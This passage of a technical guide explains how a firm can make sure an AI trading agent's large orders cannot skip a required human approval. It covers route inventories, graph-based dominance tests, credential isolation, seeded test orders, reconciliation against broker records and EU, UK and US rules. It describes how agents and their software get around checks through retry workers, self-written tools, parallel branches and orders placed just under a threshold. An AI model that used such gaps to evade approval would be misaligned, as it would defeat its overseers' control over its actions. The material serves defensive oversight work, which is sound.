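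The developers tried to correct this by prompting the model to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close the position. The agents stated this distance in 45% of their entries but chose the same position sizes as before. Positions with the calculation were forcibly closed 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without it. The calculation probably didn't cause the losses, since agents tended to include it when they were trading aggressively, but it didn't prevent them either. Barton and colleagues recommend adjusting leverage in the order software, which can reduce it in a volatile market regardless of what the model has written.

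## Checking every route to an action before deployment

Many of the gaps described so far were found only after orders had gone out. A firm can find some of them before the agent starts trading by tracing how orders reach the broker through its software. The search should start at the broker and work backwards, because a search that starts at the agent would miss routes that start elsewhere, such as a retry worker triggered by a queued message or a scheduled job triggered by a timer.

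### Working backwards from the broker

For the trading firm, the search could go like this:

1. List the outside effects that need control. Placing an order is the obvious one, but changing an order can turn 1,000 shares into 4,000, and cancelling one can remove a stop-loss.
2. List every credential that permits one of these effects, and every place that holds a copy. The broker's own list of active keys and logins is a useful cross-check, since it includes any that the firm has forgotten.
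3. Find every function and service that uses one of these credentials or calls the broker's interface.
4. Trace the callers of each one, and then their callers, until the trace reaches whatever starts the process: a model's tool call, a timer, a queued message or a person.
5. Mark on each trace where a check takes place and which facts it reads.

*ZeroGate* (2026), which covers the move from logging an agent's actions to blocking them, lists routes that need a check: retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a vendor's library, shell commands and background workers. The trading firm should also check routes through sub-agents, the screen where traders enter orders by hand, and the scripts technicians run after a crash.

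An agent that can write code may create a new route after deployment. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own email function, bypassing the email tool that has the check. A list of routes made before deployment can't include that function, so the firm also has to restrict what the agent's code can reach.

Developers can easily overestimate how many routes have a check. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes building checks on agents' tools into an operating system, originally claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system passed through a check. A later automated count found 59 paths, 43 of which had a check, and the author withdrew the claim. A reviewer should therefore ask for the list of paths as well as the percentage checked.

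Listing the routes first also makes the search more effective. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) looked for 30 known access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications with a median of 220 routes. A language-model agent that searched the code freely found three. Their system, using the same model, found 19 by mapping every route and then examining them one at a time. The undirected agent chose what to read as it went and kept no record of what it had skipped, and a human reviewer could easily do the same.

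### Testing whether a check dominates an action

In a control-flow graph, each node is a step a program can take, with an arrow to every step that can come next. A check dominates an action if every path from the start to the action passes through the check. Defining complete mediation as dominance lets software test for it.

Suppose the trading firm's developers are worried about delays. If the policy check doesn't answer within two seconds, the agent's software puts the order in a retry queue, and a retry worker sends it to the broker:

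```
start        -> agent
agent        -> check
check        -> send          (verdict: allow)
check        -> officer       (verdict: require approval)
officer      -> check         (after approval)
agent        -> retry_queue   (check timed out)
retry_queue  -> retry_worker
retry_worker -> send
```

The test for dominance is to delete `check` and its arrows, then look for a remaining path from `start` to `send`. Here, one remains through `retry_queue` and `retry_worker`, so a $320,000 order can skip the risk officer whenever the policy engine is slow.

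Replacing the last arrow with `retry_worker -> check` fixes the gap. After that change, deleting `check` leaves no route to `send`. An order that times out waits in the queue until the check completes, then goes to the officer if it is large. A tester who tried a large order while the engine was fast would have missed the gap, but anyone can find it in the graph without slowing the engine down.

Some routes to `send` bypass the officer, as they should, because orders of $250,000 or less can go out without approval. For a rule with a threshold, the reviewer has to confirm that every route to the action passes through the check, and separately that the check releases a large order only after approval.

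*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar test for agents built with four common frameworks. The basic version checks only whether the graph contains a human step somewhere, so the trading firm's faulty graph would pass because it includes the officer. A stricter option deletes every human step and flags any sensitive tool that is still reachable. It would catch the retry route, but it would also flag the legitimate route for small orders.

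Ten of the 18 workflows in the study had no human step. The authors wrote these workflows and included known faults, so the figure is not an estimate for real systems. In LangGraph programs, the software recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss a step named `officer`. If the retry worker is a separate program outside the framework, it won't appear in the graph.

The graph also has to show which steps can run at the same time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch that was waiting, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead. As with the two bank trades described earlier, the broker may receive half of a plan while the officer is still deciding on the other half.

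In Khan's tests with live models, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic benchmark tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault may stay hidden for a long time in ordinary use.

### When an order passes the check and still goes wrong

Dominance establishes only that the check runs. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets four further conditions for checks in web applications. The check must use the requester's real identity, concern the same object that the action affects, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the action. For example, a check that someone may read a record is not strong enough for an action that changes it.

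A check in a business-intelligence product ran every time but approved everyone. Before deleting an access token, the software tested whether the user could delete a token with a certain description. But it filled in that description with the user's own details, so the user always appeared to be the owner. Any logged-in user who knew the identifier of another person's token could delete it. A language model that read the code reported no flaw, because the check looked normal.

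The trading firm could have similar trouble with code like this:

```
verdict = engine.check(order)
log(verdict)
order.quantity = add_spare_cash(order)
broker.send(order)
```

Every path to `broker.send` passes through `engine.check`, so the check dominates the action. But the code only logs the verdict, so the order goes out even if the engine rejects it.

The third line is a separate fault, because it changes the order after the check. Suppose the officer has approved 4,000 shares at $80, so the engine returns "allow". If the account has another $80,000 available, `add_spare_cash` raises the quantity to 5,000, and the broker receives a $400,000 order that nobody approved. The corrected version settles the quantity first and makes a copy that later code cannot change:

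```
order.quantity = add_spare_cash(order)
final = read_only_copy(order)
if engine.check(final) == "allow":
    broker.send(final)
else:
    hold_or_reject(final)
```

The value that is checked can differ from the value that is executed, even if no code changes the trade order. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a system in which one check reads the file path in an agent's request and another reads the resolved path, which may point to a different file. Similarly, a ticker can refer to different companies on different exchanges, so the policy engine needs to check the exact instrument that the broker will trade.

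Comparing the outgoing order with the approval record can catch changes that a reviewer missed in the code. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) makes a similar comparison for web-browsing agents. But a firm can't assume that its agent framework does this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined whether eight agent runtimes tied an approval to the exact action. Three did, one partly did, and four did not.

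### Searching code for missing checks

Researchers have been automating this kind of search for more than 20 years. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) applied static analysis, which examines code without running it, to Linux Security Modules. This framework adds hooks to the kernel, the core of the operating system. At each hook, the kernel calls a security module that can refuse an operation. Developers had placed the hooks by hand in many parts of the kernel, so they could easily have missed some.

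The study covered the file system, memory management, networking and communication between processes in Linux 2.4.9. The researchers labelled each sensitive object "unchecked" where a function first obtained it and "checked" after it had passed a hook. They also marked the functions that needed a checked object. A tool called CQUAL then reported every path on which an unchecked object could reach one of those functions.

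CQUAL produced 524 reports, 431 of them in networking, and most were false alarms. About three quarters came from harmless functions, such as those that count how many programs are using a file or clear a data structure before its first use. The automatic marking included these functions because they modify sensitive data structures, but they need no permission. After the researchers identified them by hand, 126 reports remained.

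At least one report revealed a flaw that an attacker could exploit. To lock a file, a program gave the kernel a number identifying it. The kernel looked up the file and checked it, but then passed only the number to the locking function, which looked up the file again. Between the two lookups, another part of the program could make the number refer to a different file, which the kernel would then lock without checking. Kernel developers adopted a fix.

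Zhang and colleagues point out that running ordinary programs would probably not have exposed this flaw, because the number normally refers to the same file both times. A trading firm would have the same flaw if its approval step checked order 5519 and passed only that number to the order sender, which then reloaded the order from a database.

Other reports concerned operations that the kernel started itself, such as saving a crashed program's memory to a file. Some of these operations skipped checks that apply when a program requests the same operation. Scheduled jobs and recovery scripts in a trading system can skip checks in the same way. The analysis could also miss faults, because CQUAL sometimes assumed that an object had passed a check when it had not. A search with no reports does not prove that every check is in place.

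For business rules, the harder problem is working out which check the code needs. Two widely used code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of the 30 flaws in the study by Duarte and colleagues. A general scanner can't determine whether a customer should be able to open a particular invoice, because the rule depends on the application. Language models can often infer the intended rule from the surrounding code, but they also raise many false alarms. A second model confirmed only 51% of the reports that ABSENTIA produced.

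Yang and colleagues address this by letting the language model report a problem but not rule one out. The model lists the data accesses that need a check and the lines of code that seem to provide it, and an ordinary program verifies those lines. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, the system flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model alone flagged 46.7%. A trading firm could divide the work the same way and never mark a route as safe on a model's output alone.

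Some newer tools are designed for agents. *Agent Audit* (2026) scans an agent's code, stored credentials and settings. In a small benchmark, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) found 23,866 possible security-sensitive operations in 67 agent projects, and treats each one as a place to start looking rather than a fault. A trading firm should treat such results the same way, because a general scanner has no information about the $250,000 rule.

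Static checks can also find faults in the rules, as Cedar's validator does. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules and compares the names in each rule with the tools' published descriptions. One faulty rule would have made every task in a retail benchmark impossible.

Formal verification goes further by proving that a component follows its specification. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the Lean proof checker to guards on agents' tool calls. These guards take facts from the organisation's own records, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that a customer has already agreed.

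Such proofs depend on assumptions about the software around the verified part. *Agenra* also has a verified core, but its proofs apply only if calls reach it one at a time. If two $200,000 orders arrive together and the firm's cap has room for only one, the surrounding software must queue them for the proof to apply. And a proof about the policy engine doesn't cover a retry worker that never queries the engine.

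### Giving only the enforcement point the credential

Any search can miss a route, so a firm can also make unchecked routes fail. It can give the broker credential only to the enforcement point, which uses it only after a verdict that releases the action. A retry worker that contacts the broker directly then gets an error.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three ways to keep an agent from bypassing a gateway. The weakest is to scan the agent's settings for tools that duplicate those behind the gateway. A stronger one is to put the agent on a network where the gateway is the only way out. The strongest is to keep all credentials on the gateway.

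The network restriction refuses by default, so, as Khan notes, a tool that bypasses the check by mistake fails the first time it runs. But network restrictions don't cover actions that begin without a network connection. If a nightly job reads orders from a shared folder and sends them with its own key, an agent that can write to that folder can place orders. The folder is part of the route, which is another reason to trace callers backwards. Removing a tool from the list shown to the agent doesn't close a route either. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a hidden tool still needs a check if it remains callable.

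Organisations may have more copies of their credentials than they realise. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of healthcare agents that found credentials in shell start-up files, project folders and settings files that every user of the machine could read. The remedy was a separate program that held the keys and added them to the agent's requests. In a trading firm, that program would also have to query the policy engine. If it added the broker key to every well-formed order, the agent could make the $320,000 purchase without having the key.

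Moving a key to the enforcement point does not disable old copies. The firm should have the broker issue a new key directly to the enforcement point and cancel the old ones, preferably while the market is closed. If a program then stops working, it was probably using an old key, and its route should be added to the list. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that secure storage does not reduce what a key can do, so the new key should permit only what the firm needs. A trader with a password for the broker's website still has an unchecked route, which the firm has to close or restrict at the broker.

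Emergency access is harder to reconcile with this design. If the enforcement point holds the only key and breaks down, the firm can't cancel its orders. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which gives a single component the power to change cloud systems, leaves human emergency access outside its automated path. A trading firm needs something similar, but a second key creates a route that the enforcement point doesn't check. If the firm's broker offers a key that can only cancel orders, the firm should use that. Otherwise it can require two people to unlock the emergency key, alert the risk officer whenever someone uses it, and replace it afterwards.

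A fault in the enforcement point itself can affect every order. Khan built a small gate for agents' actions and found a serious bug in it with randomised tests. If a program resubmitted a held action and marked it as not needing approval, the gate released the action but left the original request pending. A later approval would have released the action a second time. For the trading firm, that could mean buying $640,000 of shares on an approval for $320,000.

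Khan fixed the bug, and formal checking then found another. The trading firm should therefore keep its enforcement point small enough to test thoroughly, and keep the broker's own limits as a separate safeguard. The enforcement point should also determine whether an order needs approval, instead of relying on what the caller reports.

### Evidence to request

Before the agent goes live, a reviewer should ask for the route inventory. For the trading firm, part of it might look like this:

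| Route | Credential | Check | Owner of any exception | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's `place_order` tool | Enforcement point's key | $250,000 rule | No exception | A $320,000 order waits for the officer |
| Retry worker | Enforcement point's key | $250,000 rule | No exception | The same order waits after a timeout |
| Evening rebalancing job | Enforcement point's key | $250,000 rule | No exception | A large rebalancing order waits |
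| Broker's website | Trader's login | Broker's limit only | Head of trading, until 31 March | The broker rejects an order above its limit |
| Emergency cancellation | Cancel-only key | Two people unlock the key | Head of operations, until 30 June | The broker rejects a purchase made with this key |

The staff should record in the inventory how they compiled it, so that the reviewer can repeat part of the work. For example, the reviewer can choose a key from the broker's list and ask which row of the inventory it belongs to, and if nobody knows, the inventory is incomplete.

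The reviewer also needs a map from each rule to the code that enforces it. For the $250,000 rule, the map would identify the version the engine is running, the line that queries the engine, the fields and units it sends, and the line that holds the order. If a rule has no matching code, nothing enforces it. The reviewer can also start from the code, because a line that sends orders but matches no rule may be an unchecked route.

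Each exception needs a named owner, a reason and an expiry date. The owner should have the authority to accept the risk, and the developer who asked for the exception usually doesn't have it. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception for a broker migration can easily still be in place two years later.

Finally, the firm needs to test each route with an order that the check should stop, because a small order that goes through shows only that the route works. *ZeroGate* also recommends trying to reach the destination directly with the agent's actual credentials, and switching off the gate to confirm that no other worker can carry out the action. The firm can run these tests in the broker's test environment before deployment and repeat them whenever someone adds a tool, a credential or a program that sends orders.

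## Testing and reconciling the live system

A route inventory describes the software as its reviewers understood it on one day. A migration, a new server or a changed setting can later disconnect a check, as happened to Hygentra's stops, which were disconnected for 13 days. Once the agent is trading, the firm can look for such faults by sending orders that its controls should block, and by checking whether each order the broker received had the required review beforehand.

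### Four tests

| Test | Set-up | Expected result | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny everything | Load a policy that denies every order, then have each program that can trade try to send one | The broker receives nothing, and the engine logs a denial for each attempt | A route that skips the engine, or an enforcement point that ignores the verdict |
| Seeded order | Submit a $320,000 purchase | The order waits for the officer, and the broker receives it once, after approval | A units mistake, a missing field, log-only mode, or a verdict the software doesn't recognise |
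| Outage | Stop the policy engine, then submit a small order and a large one | Neither reaches the broker, and staff receive an alert | Software that fails open, or a retry worker that sends orders without a verdict |
| Withheld decision | Submit the $320,000 purchase and have the officer ignore it until the deadline passes | The order expires or goes to a deputy, and the broker receives nothing | An approval step that releases orders when time runs out, or that only displays an alert |

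The deny-all test is the easiest to interpret, because any new order at the broker means a fault. If the engine's log has no entry for that order, the order never reached the engine. If the log contains a denial, the enforcement point didn't act on it.

The test can also pass because a program never tried to trade. The evening rebalancing job, for example, may have had nothing to rebalance. The tester should first confirm that each program can send a small order under the normal policy, then load the denial and repeat the attempts. If the engine runs its rules in sequence, as Chainlink's does, the denial must be the first rule. Otherwise an earlier rule may allow the order, and the tester may look for a wiring fault that doesn't exist.

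Even a genuine pass on the test for denied orders doesn't show that required approvals are enforced. An enforcement point that doesn't recognise "require approval" may still block every denied order, so only a seeded order that requires approval will expose the fault.

The seeded order has to enter the system where the agent's orders do. The tester can replace the model's reply with a prepared tool call, so that the test doesn't depend on whether the model produces a suitable order that day. One order could be for 3,125 shares at $80, which is worth exactly $250,000 and should pass without review, and another for 3,126 shares, which should wait for review. A market order without a price and an option on the same shares would test whether the rule has the data it needs. The officer should also reject at least one order, because software that sends an order after any answer, even a rejection,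 will pass a test in which the officer always approves.

The outage test should cover both a stopped engine and an overloaded one, because software often handles them differently. A stopped engine usually causes an immediate connection error, whereas an overloaded one may not answer. The tester should also confirm that staff can still cancel orders, then watch what happens when the engine restarts. Orders that piled up in the meantime should go through the engine's check before they go out.

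When the officer withholds a decision, the tester can, with little extra work, restart the approval software while the order waits to see whether the hold survives a crash. The tester can also have the officer approve after the deadline to see whether a late approval still releases the order. Citigroup's alerts for large orders would have failed this test immediately.

### Running them safely, and why staging is not enough

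These tests should first run in a staging environment, a copy of the system that isn't connected to the market. EU law already requires something similar of investment firms that trade by algorithm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets the technical standards for these firms under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The UK has kept its own version in the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*.

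Under RTS 6, a firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from its live one. It can build that environment itself or use one from a trading venue, a vendor or the broker that gives it electronic access to the market, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. It must also run a stress test every year, with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The outage test fits well into that stress test, because a policy engine is most likely to stop responding under heavy traffic.

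Software that holds an order in staging may still fail to hold one in the live system. RTS 6 defines a production environment to include order routing, market data, databases and risk controls, and any of these may have different settings in staging. The staging gateway may enforce verdicts while the live one only logs them. The live order sender may have the address of an old engine. Staging tests also won't reveal a forgotten copy of the live broker key, because staging uses a different key.

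Even a test in production can miss a fault if it reaches only part of the system. At Knight, seven of eight servers had the right code, so a single test order sent to a random server would have had a seven-in-eight chance of passing. A tester would have needed to send an order to each server to be sure of reaching the faulty one.

The danger is that a failed test in production places a real order. There are several ways to limit the damage:

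- **Use a test account with almost no money in it.** If the $320,000 order gets through, the broker rejects it for lack of funds. The test has still failed, because the broker should never have received the order.
- **Set a low threshold for that account.** A permanent rule could require approval for any order above $100 in the test account. A $200 purchase then tests the live connection for very little money.
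- **Use the venue's own facilities.** Some exchanges list test symbols that members can trade without affecting any real company's shares.
- **Choose the time carefully.** The deny-all and outage tests interrupt trading, so they suit a weekend. A broker may queue a weekend order for the next opening, so staff should check for anything that got through and cancel it.

The small purchase tests the approval step only because the threshold is low. An ordinary $200 order will go through whether or not that step is connected. The FCA found in its 2025 review that trading firms submit small pilot trades to the live market and examine them closely. This is a good way to see whether an algorithm behaves as expected, but it tests an approval step only if the trades are large enough to require approval. The low threshold doesn't test the $250,000 figure itself, so the firm still needs the staging test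 for that.

If a test account has its own key, testing it doesn't show who else holds the key to the main account, so the firm has to check the broker's list of keys. Testers should also avoid placing real orders at prices where they don't intend to trade. Other traders can see such orders and may react to them, and surveillance software may well flag them as attempted manipulation.

RTS 6 limits the damage from faults that testing misses. Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must cap the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions taken and the number of venues used. According to the regulation's preamble, these caps should be cautious even if the algorithm has worked well on another venue, and the firm should monitor the algorithm more closely at first.

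### Starting from the broker's records

Tests cover the orders that a tester thought of. Reconciliation covers the orders that actually went out. For the $250,000 rule, it could work like this:

1. Obtain from the broker every order it received on any of the firm's accounts, including rejected and cancelled orders, and every amendment.
2. Work out which orders needed review under the rule in force at the time. Use separate code for this, since a copy of the engine's rule would also copy its units mistake. For a market order, use the quote from the moment the firm sent it.
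3. Find each order's decision record by its identifier, then compare the instrument, side, quantity, price and account.
4. Find the approval. Confirm that an authorised person gave it before the order went out, that it had not expired, and that no other order had used it.
5. Look for approvals that match no order. The order may have gone to a second broker that nobody included in step 1.

For this to work, the order has to carry the firm's identifier, because the broker will assign its own number. An order that arrives without the firm's identifier is suspicious for that reason alone. If the approval is timed at 10:05:02 and the order at 10:05:01, the firm may have skipped a review, or the two clocks may just be out of sync.

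An order that bypasses the policy engine leaves no entry in the engine's log, so an auditor who starts from that log will find that the engine evaluated every order in it, no matter how many others bypassed the engine. Auditors may be tempted to start there because the log is close at hand and already in the right format.

Investment firms already do part of this work, because RTS 6 requires them to reconcile their own trading logs with the records of venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time where those parties supply the information in real time. The rules cover trades, outstanding orders and exposures but don't mention approvals, so a firm has to add the comparison with decision records itself.

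The same method works for changes to the agent. RTS 6 requires firms to record what each material software change was, who made it and when, and who approved it. A firm can compare these records with the running configuration. Two Sigma's procedures never included this comparison.

Decision records are often too incomplete for the comparison. Nian and colleagues report that agents' logs frequently leave out retries, fallbacks and approvals. They distinguish the share of relevant actions that appear in a record from the share of needed details that each entry contains, since a log can list every order and still omit the quantity. They also prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many entries there are. If the firm's approvals carry a date but no time, for instance, an order approved and sent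 on the same day should be marked "cannot tell" rather than counted as a pass.

A missing entry is ambiguous too, because the engine may never have received the order, or it may have evaluated it and lost the record. Numbering the records consecutively helps, because a lost record then leaves a gap. The firm should also prevent staff from adding or editing entries afterwards. Nian and colleagues rank the possible protections. An append-only log is better than an ordinary database, a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one is better still, and digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the firm's system.

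### Eight skipped reviews out of 60

Over 25 trading days, the firm's broker received 10,000 orders, of which 60 were worth more than $250,000. The firm found decision records for 55 of the 60, and 52 of those had valid approvals from before execution. The engine's record numbers had no gaps.

| Group | Orders | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated and approved before execution | 52 | The connection worked, so only the quality of the reviews remains in question |
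| Evaluated but not held | 3 | The rule, the enforcement point or the approval step, depending on the recorded verdict |
| Never evaluated | 5 | The program and the credential that sent the order |

The firm skipped 5 + 3 = 8 of 60 required reviews, or 13.3%. An auditor who started from the engine's log would have found three skipped reviews out of 55, or 5.5%. An auditor who started from the approval records would have found 52 proper approvals and no skipped reviews. Dividing the eight by all 10,000 orders would give a misleading 0.08%, because 9,940 of those orders never needed a review.

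For the three orders that the engine evaluated, the recorded verdict helps locate the fault. If the engine returned "allow", the fault is probably in the rule or its data, such as a value given in thousands of dollars. If it returned "require approval" and the order went out immediately, the enforcement point, perhaps in log-only mode, didn't hold the order. If the order waited and then went out without an answer, the approval step probably released it at the deadline. If the approval was for different terms, code probably changed the order afterwards.

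The firm has to look outside the engine to trace the five orders that the engine never evaluated. The broker can often identify the key or login used to place each order. If all five used the evening rebalancing job's key, that job is how they bypassed the engine. If they came through the agent's own connection a few seconds after the engine timed out, the retry worker is the more likely source.

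The smaller orders can reveal the same route much sooner. They didn't need approval, but each should still have a decision record with the result "allow". If the rebalancing job bypasses the engine and sends 30 small orders a night, 750 orders will lack records after 25 days. The firm could find the gap on the first night, before the job places a large order, which is a good reason to reconcile all 10,000 orders and not just the 60.

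### What a clean sample can show

A program can check 60 orders in a moment, so there's no need to sample them. Sampling is useful when a person has to do the checking, such as when the officer gives approvals by phone and someone has to listen to the recordings.

Suppose an auditor checks n required reviews, chosen independently and at random, and finds that none was skipped. If the firm really skips a share p of its reviews, the chance of such a clean sample is

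(1 − p)ⁿ

If a share p of reviews is skipped, the chance that n checks find no skipped reviews is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper bound on the share skipped. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 60 clean checks it is about 5%, and after 300 it is about 1%. A firm that wants to rule out a rate above one in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean checks.

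The auditor has to draw the sample from the orders that needed review. A random sample of 300 of the firm's 10,000 orders would include only about two large ones and would have a 78% chance of missing all eight skipped reviews. A random sample of 30 of the 60 large orders would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one skipped review, with a tenth as many orders to check.

The bound also doesn't cover routes that the sample leaves out. If a tester sends 300 varied large orders through `place_order` and the officer receives every one, that is good evidence about `place_order`. But if the rebalancing job sends a tenth of the firm's large orders and bypasses the engine, the firm is skipping about 10% of its reviews, ten times the supposed upper bound, however many more orders the tester sends through `place_order`.

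Seeded orders are often not independent either. Software that holds a $320,000 purchase once will nearly always hold an identical purchase a minute later, so 300 copies of the same order amount to little more than one test. The firm would learn more from 30 orders that differ in route, server, instrument and order type, even though the formula gives a weaker bound for the smaller sample. Any bound applies only to the configuration that was running when the auditor took the sample.

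### Noticing when a rule falls silent

Between tests, the firm needs alerts that reveal when a check has been disconnected. The most direct alert compares the number of orders the broker received with the number of decision records that released an order, throughout the day. Any order without a matching record should trigger an alert immediately, whatever its size.

A second alert should fire when a rule that normally triggers stops doing so. If the $250,000 rule holds an average of two orders a day, and large orders arrive independently, the chance of a day with no held orders is 14%. The chance of three such days in a row is about one in 400, so that would be a reasonable point to alert someone. In practice large orders tend to cluster, so the firm should adjust the waiting time to its own history.

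A working rule may produce no alerts because the market is quiet or because another control is rejecting the orders first. Nandi and colleagues found that their gates blocked every order that could have set off the self-matching alert. The broker's records and the gate's rejections will usually show whether a lack of alerts is harmless. So will a daily seeded order from the test account, which should trigger its rule even when nobody is trading.

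An alert of this kind would have caught the failure at the FCA's Firm A, whose insider-dealing alert produced nothing for more than three years, but not those at Firm B or Firm C, whose systems kept producing alerts for other trades. A firm therefore needs a separate count for each route and kind of instrument. Counting doesn't work for a rule that triggers only twice a year, so the firm has to test that rule with a seeded order.

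FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) describes related faults in brokers' surveillance of customers' trading. Some firms set thresholds too high or too low to identify meaningful activity, or failed to re-evaluate them when their business or the market changed. Some also failed to review alerts promptly. Silent-rule alerts would be useless too if nobody read them, as happened with Knight's 97 emails.

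Other changes are more gradual. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece for investment professionals, recommends tracking how often an agent operates near its limits and where people override it. It warns that firms widen limits to reduce overrides and then never tighten them. For the trading agent, a growing number of orders between $240,000 and $250,000 would be worth investigating. A prompt edit that mentions the threshold might be enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't avoiding the officer on purpose.

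RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, but Knight's router made about 7,500 trades in five seconds. The regulation therefore also requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has repeated its trades and, after a preset number, shuts the system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A working throttle of that kind would have stopped Knight's router long before anyone understood what was wrong.

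### What RTS 6 requires, and what the FCA found

RTS 6 also requires controls that act before an order reaches the market, including price limits, maximum order values and volumes, and a cap on the number of messages. A firm must automatically block or cancel orders that could breach its own risk thresholds. These requirements do not include the trading firm's rule that a person must approve large orders.

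The regulation does require a human decision when a firm wants to send an order that its pre-trade controls have blocked. The firm can do this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated individual must authorise it. This is much stricter than letting the trader click "override" in a pop-up. A firm can reconcile these exceptions the same way as the 60 large orders.

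Every year, the firm must assess its algorithms, approval arrangements, plans for disruptions and overall compliance. The risk management function writes a validation report, the internal audit function (if the firm has one) audits it, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies. The UK updated the article on self-assessment in October 2025 but kept these duties.

A self-assessment can overlook missing controls, as Knight's reviews did. The FCA reviewed ten firms' self-assessments in 2025 and found that the assessments had improved since 2018. But some firms had left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced technology and compliance training, and some were slow to fix deficiencies they had identified.

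The review's findings on testing were mixed too. Some firms ran frequent simulations and quickly added data from new market shocks. Others considered only a narrow range of scenarios or had no formal testing policy, and firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. Most firms had a complete inventory of their algorithms, though some inventories did not list who was approved to operate each algorithm. A few firms had a useful extra check for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor.

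The FCA based its finding that pre-trade controls were adequate on the firms' assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It doesn't describe sending test orders or reconciling trades with approvals, so the finding is better evidence about how the firms designed their controls than about whether each control was connected on a given day. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, confirmed that the regulator had required two firms to provide attestations, which are formal statements about progress.

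### Guidance from 2026

The main European development in 2026 was a briefing on algorithmic trading from ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator. It covers pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing, and touches on AI. The law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, notes that the briefing isn't binding but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

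According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading with human intervention still counts as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any individual parameter of the order, other than for routing or post-trade processing. An investment firm therefore could not avoid RTS 6 by having a risk officer approve what its agent proposes.

Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the UK's FCA issued an update in November reminding firms using AI agents that they and their senior managers still have their regulatory obligations.

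FINRA has addressed agents in more detail. The risks listed in its December 2025 report include agents acting without human approval or beyond their intended authority. The report suggested that firms consider where to put human oversight and how to track and restrict an agent's actions, but it did not recommend particular tests. In January 2026, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokers were beginning to explore several kinds of agents, including some that execute trades. The post created no new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules, including those on supervision, still apply.

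FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious. Its suggested practices, as listed by Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access for agents to trading, payment or account-modification systems. Denying this access is the safest arrangement where it is practical, because an agent without any route to the market can't skip the risk officer. It would also rule out the trading agent in this example, unless a separate system placed the orders. That system would then need the same tests, because a program that sends whatever the agent recommends effectively gives the agent access to the market.
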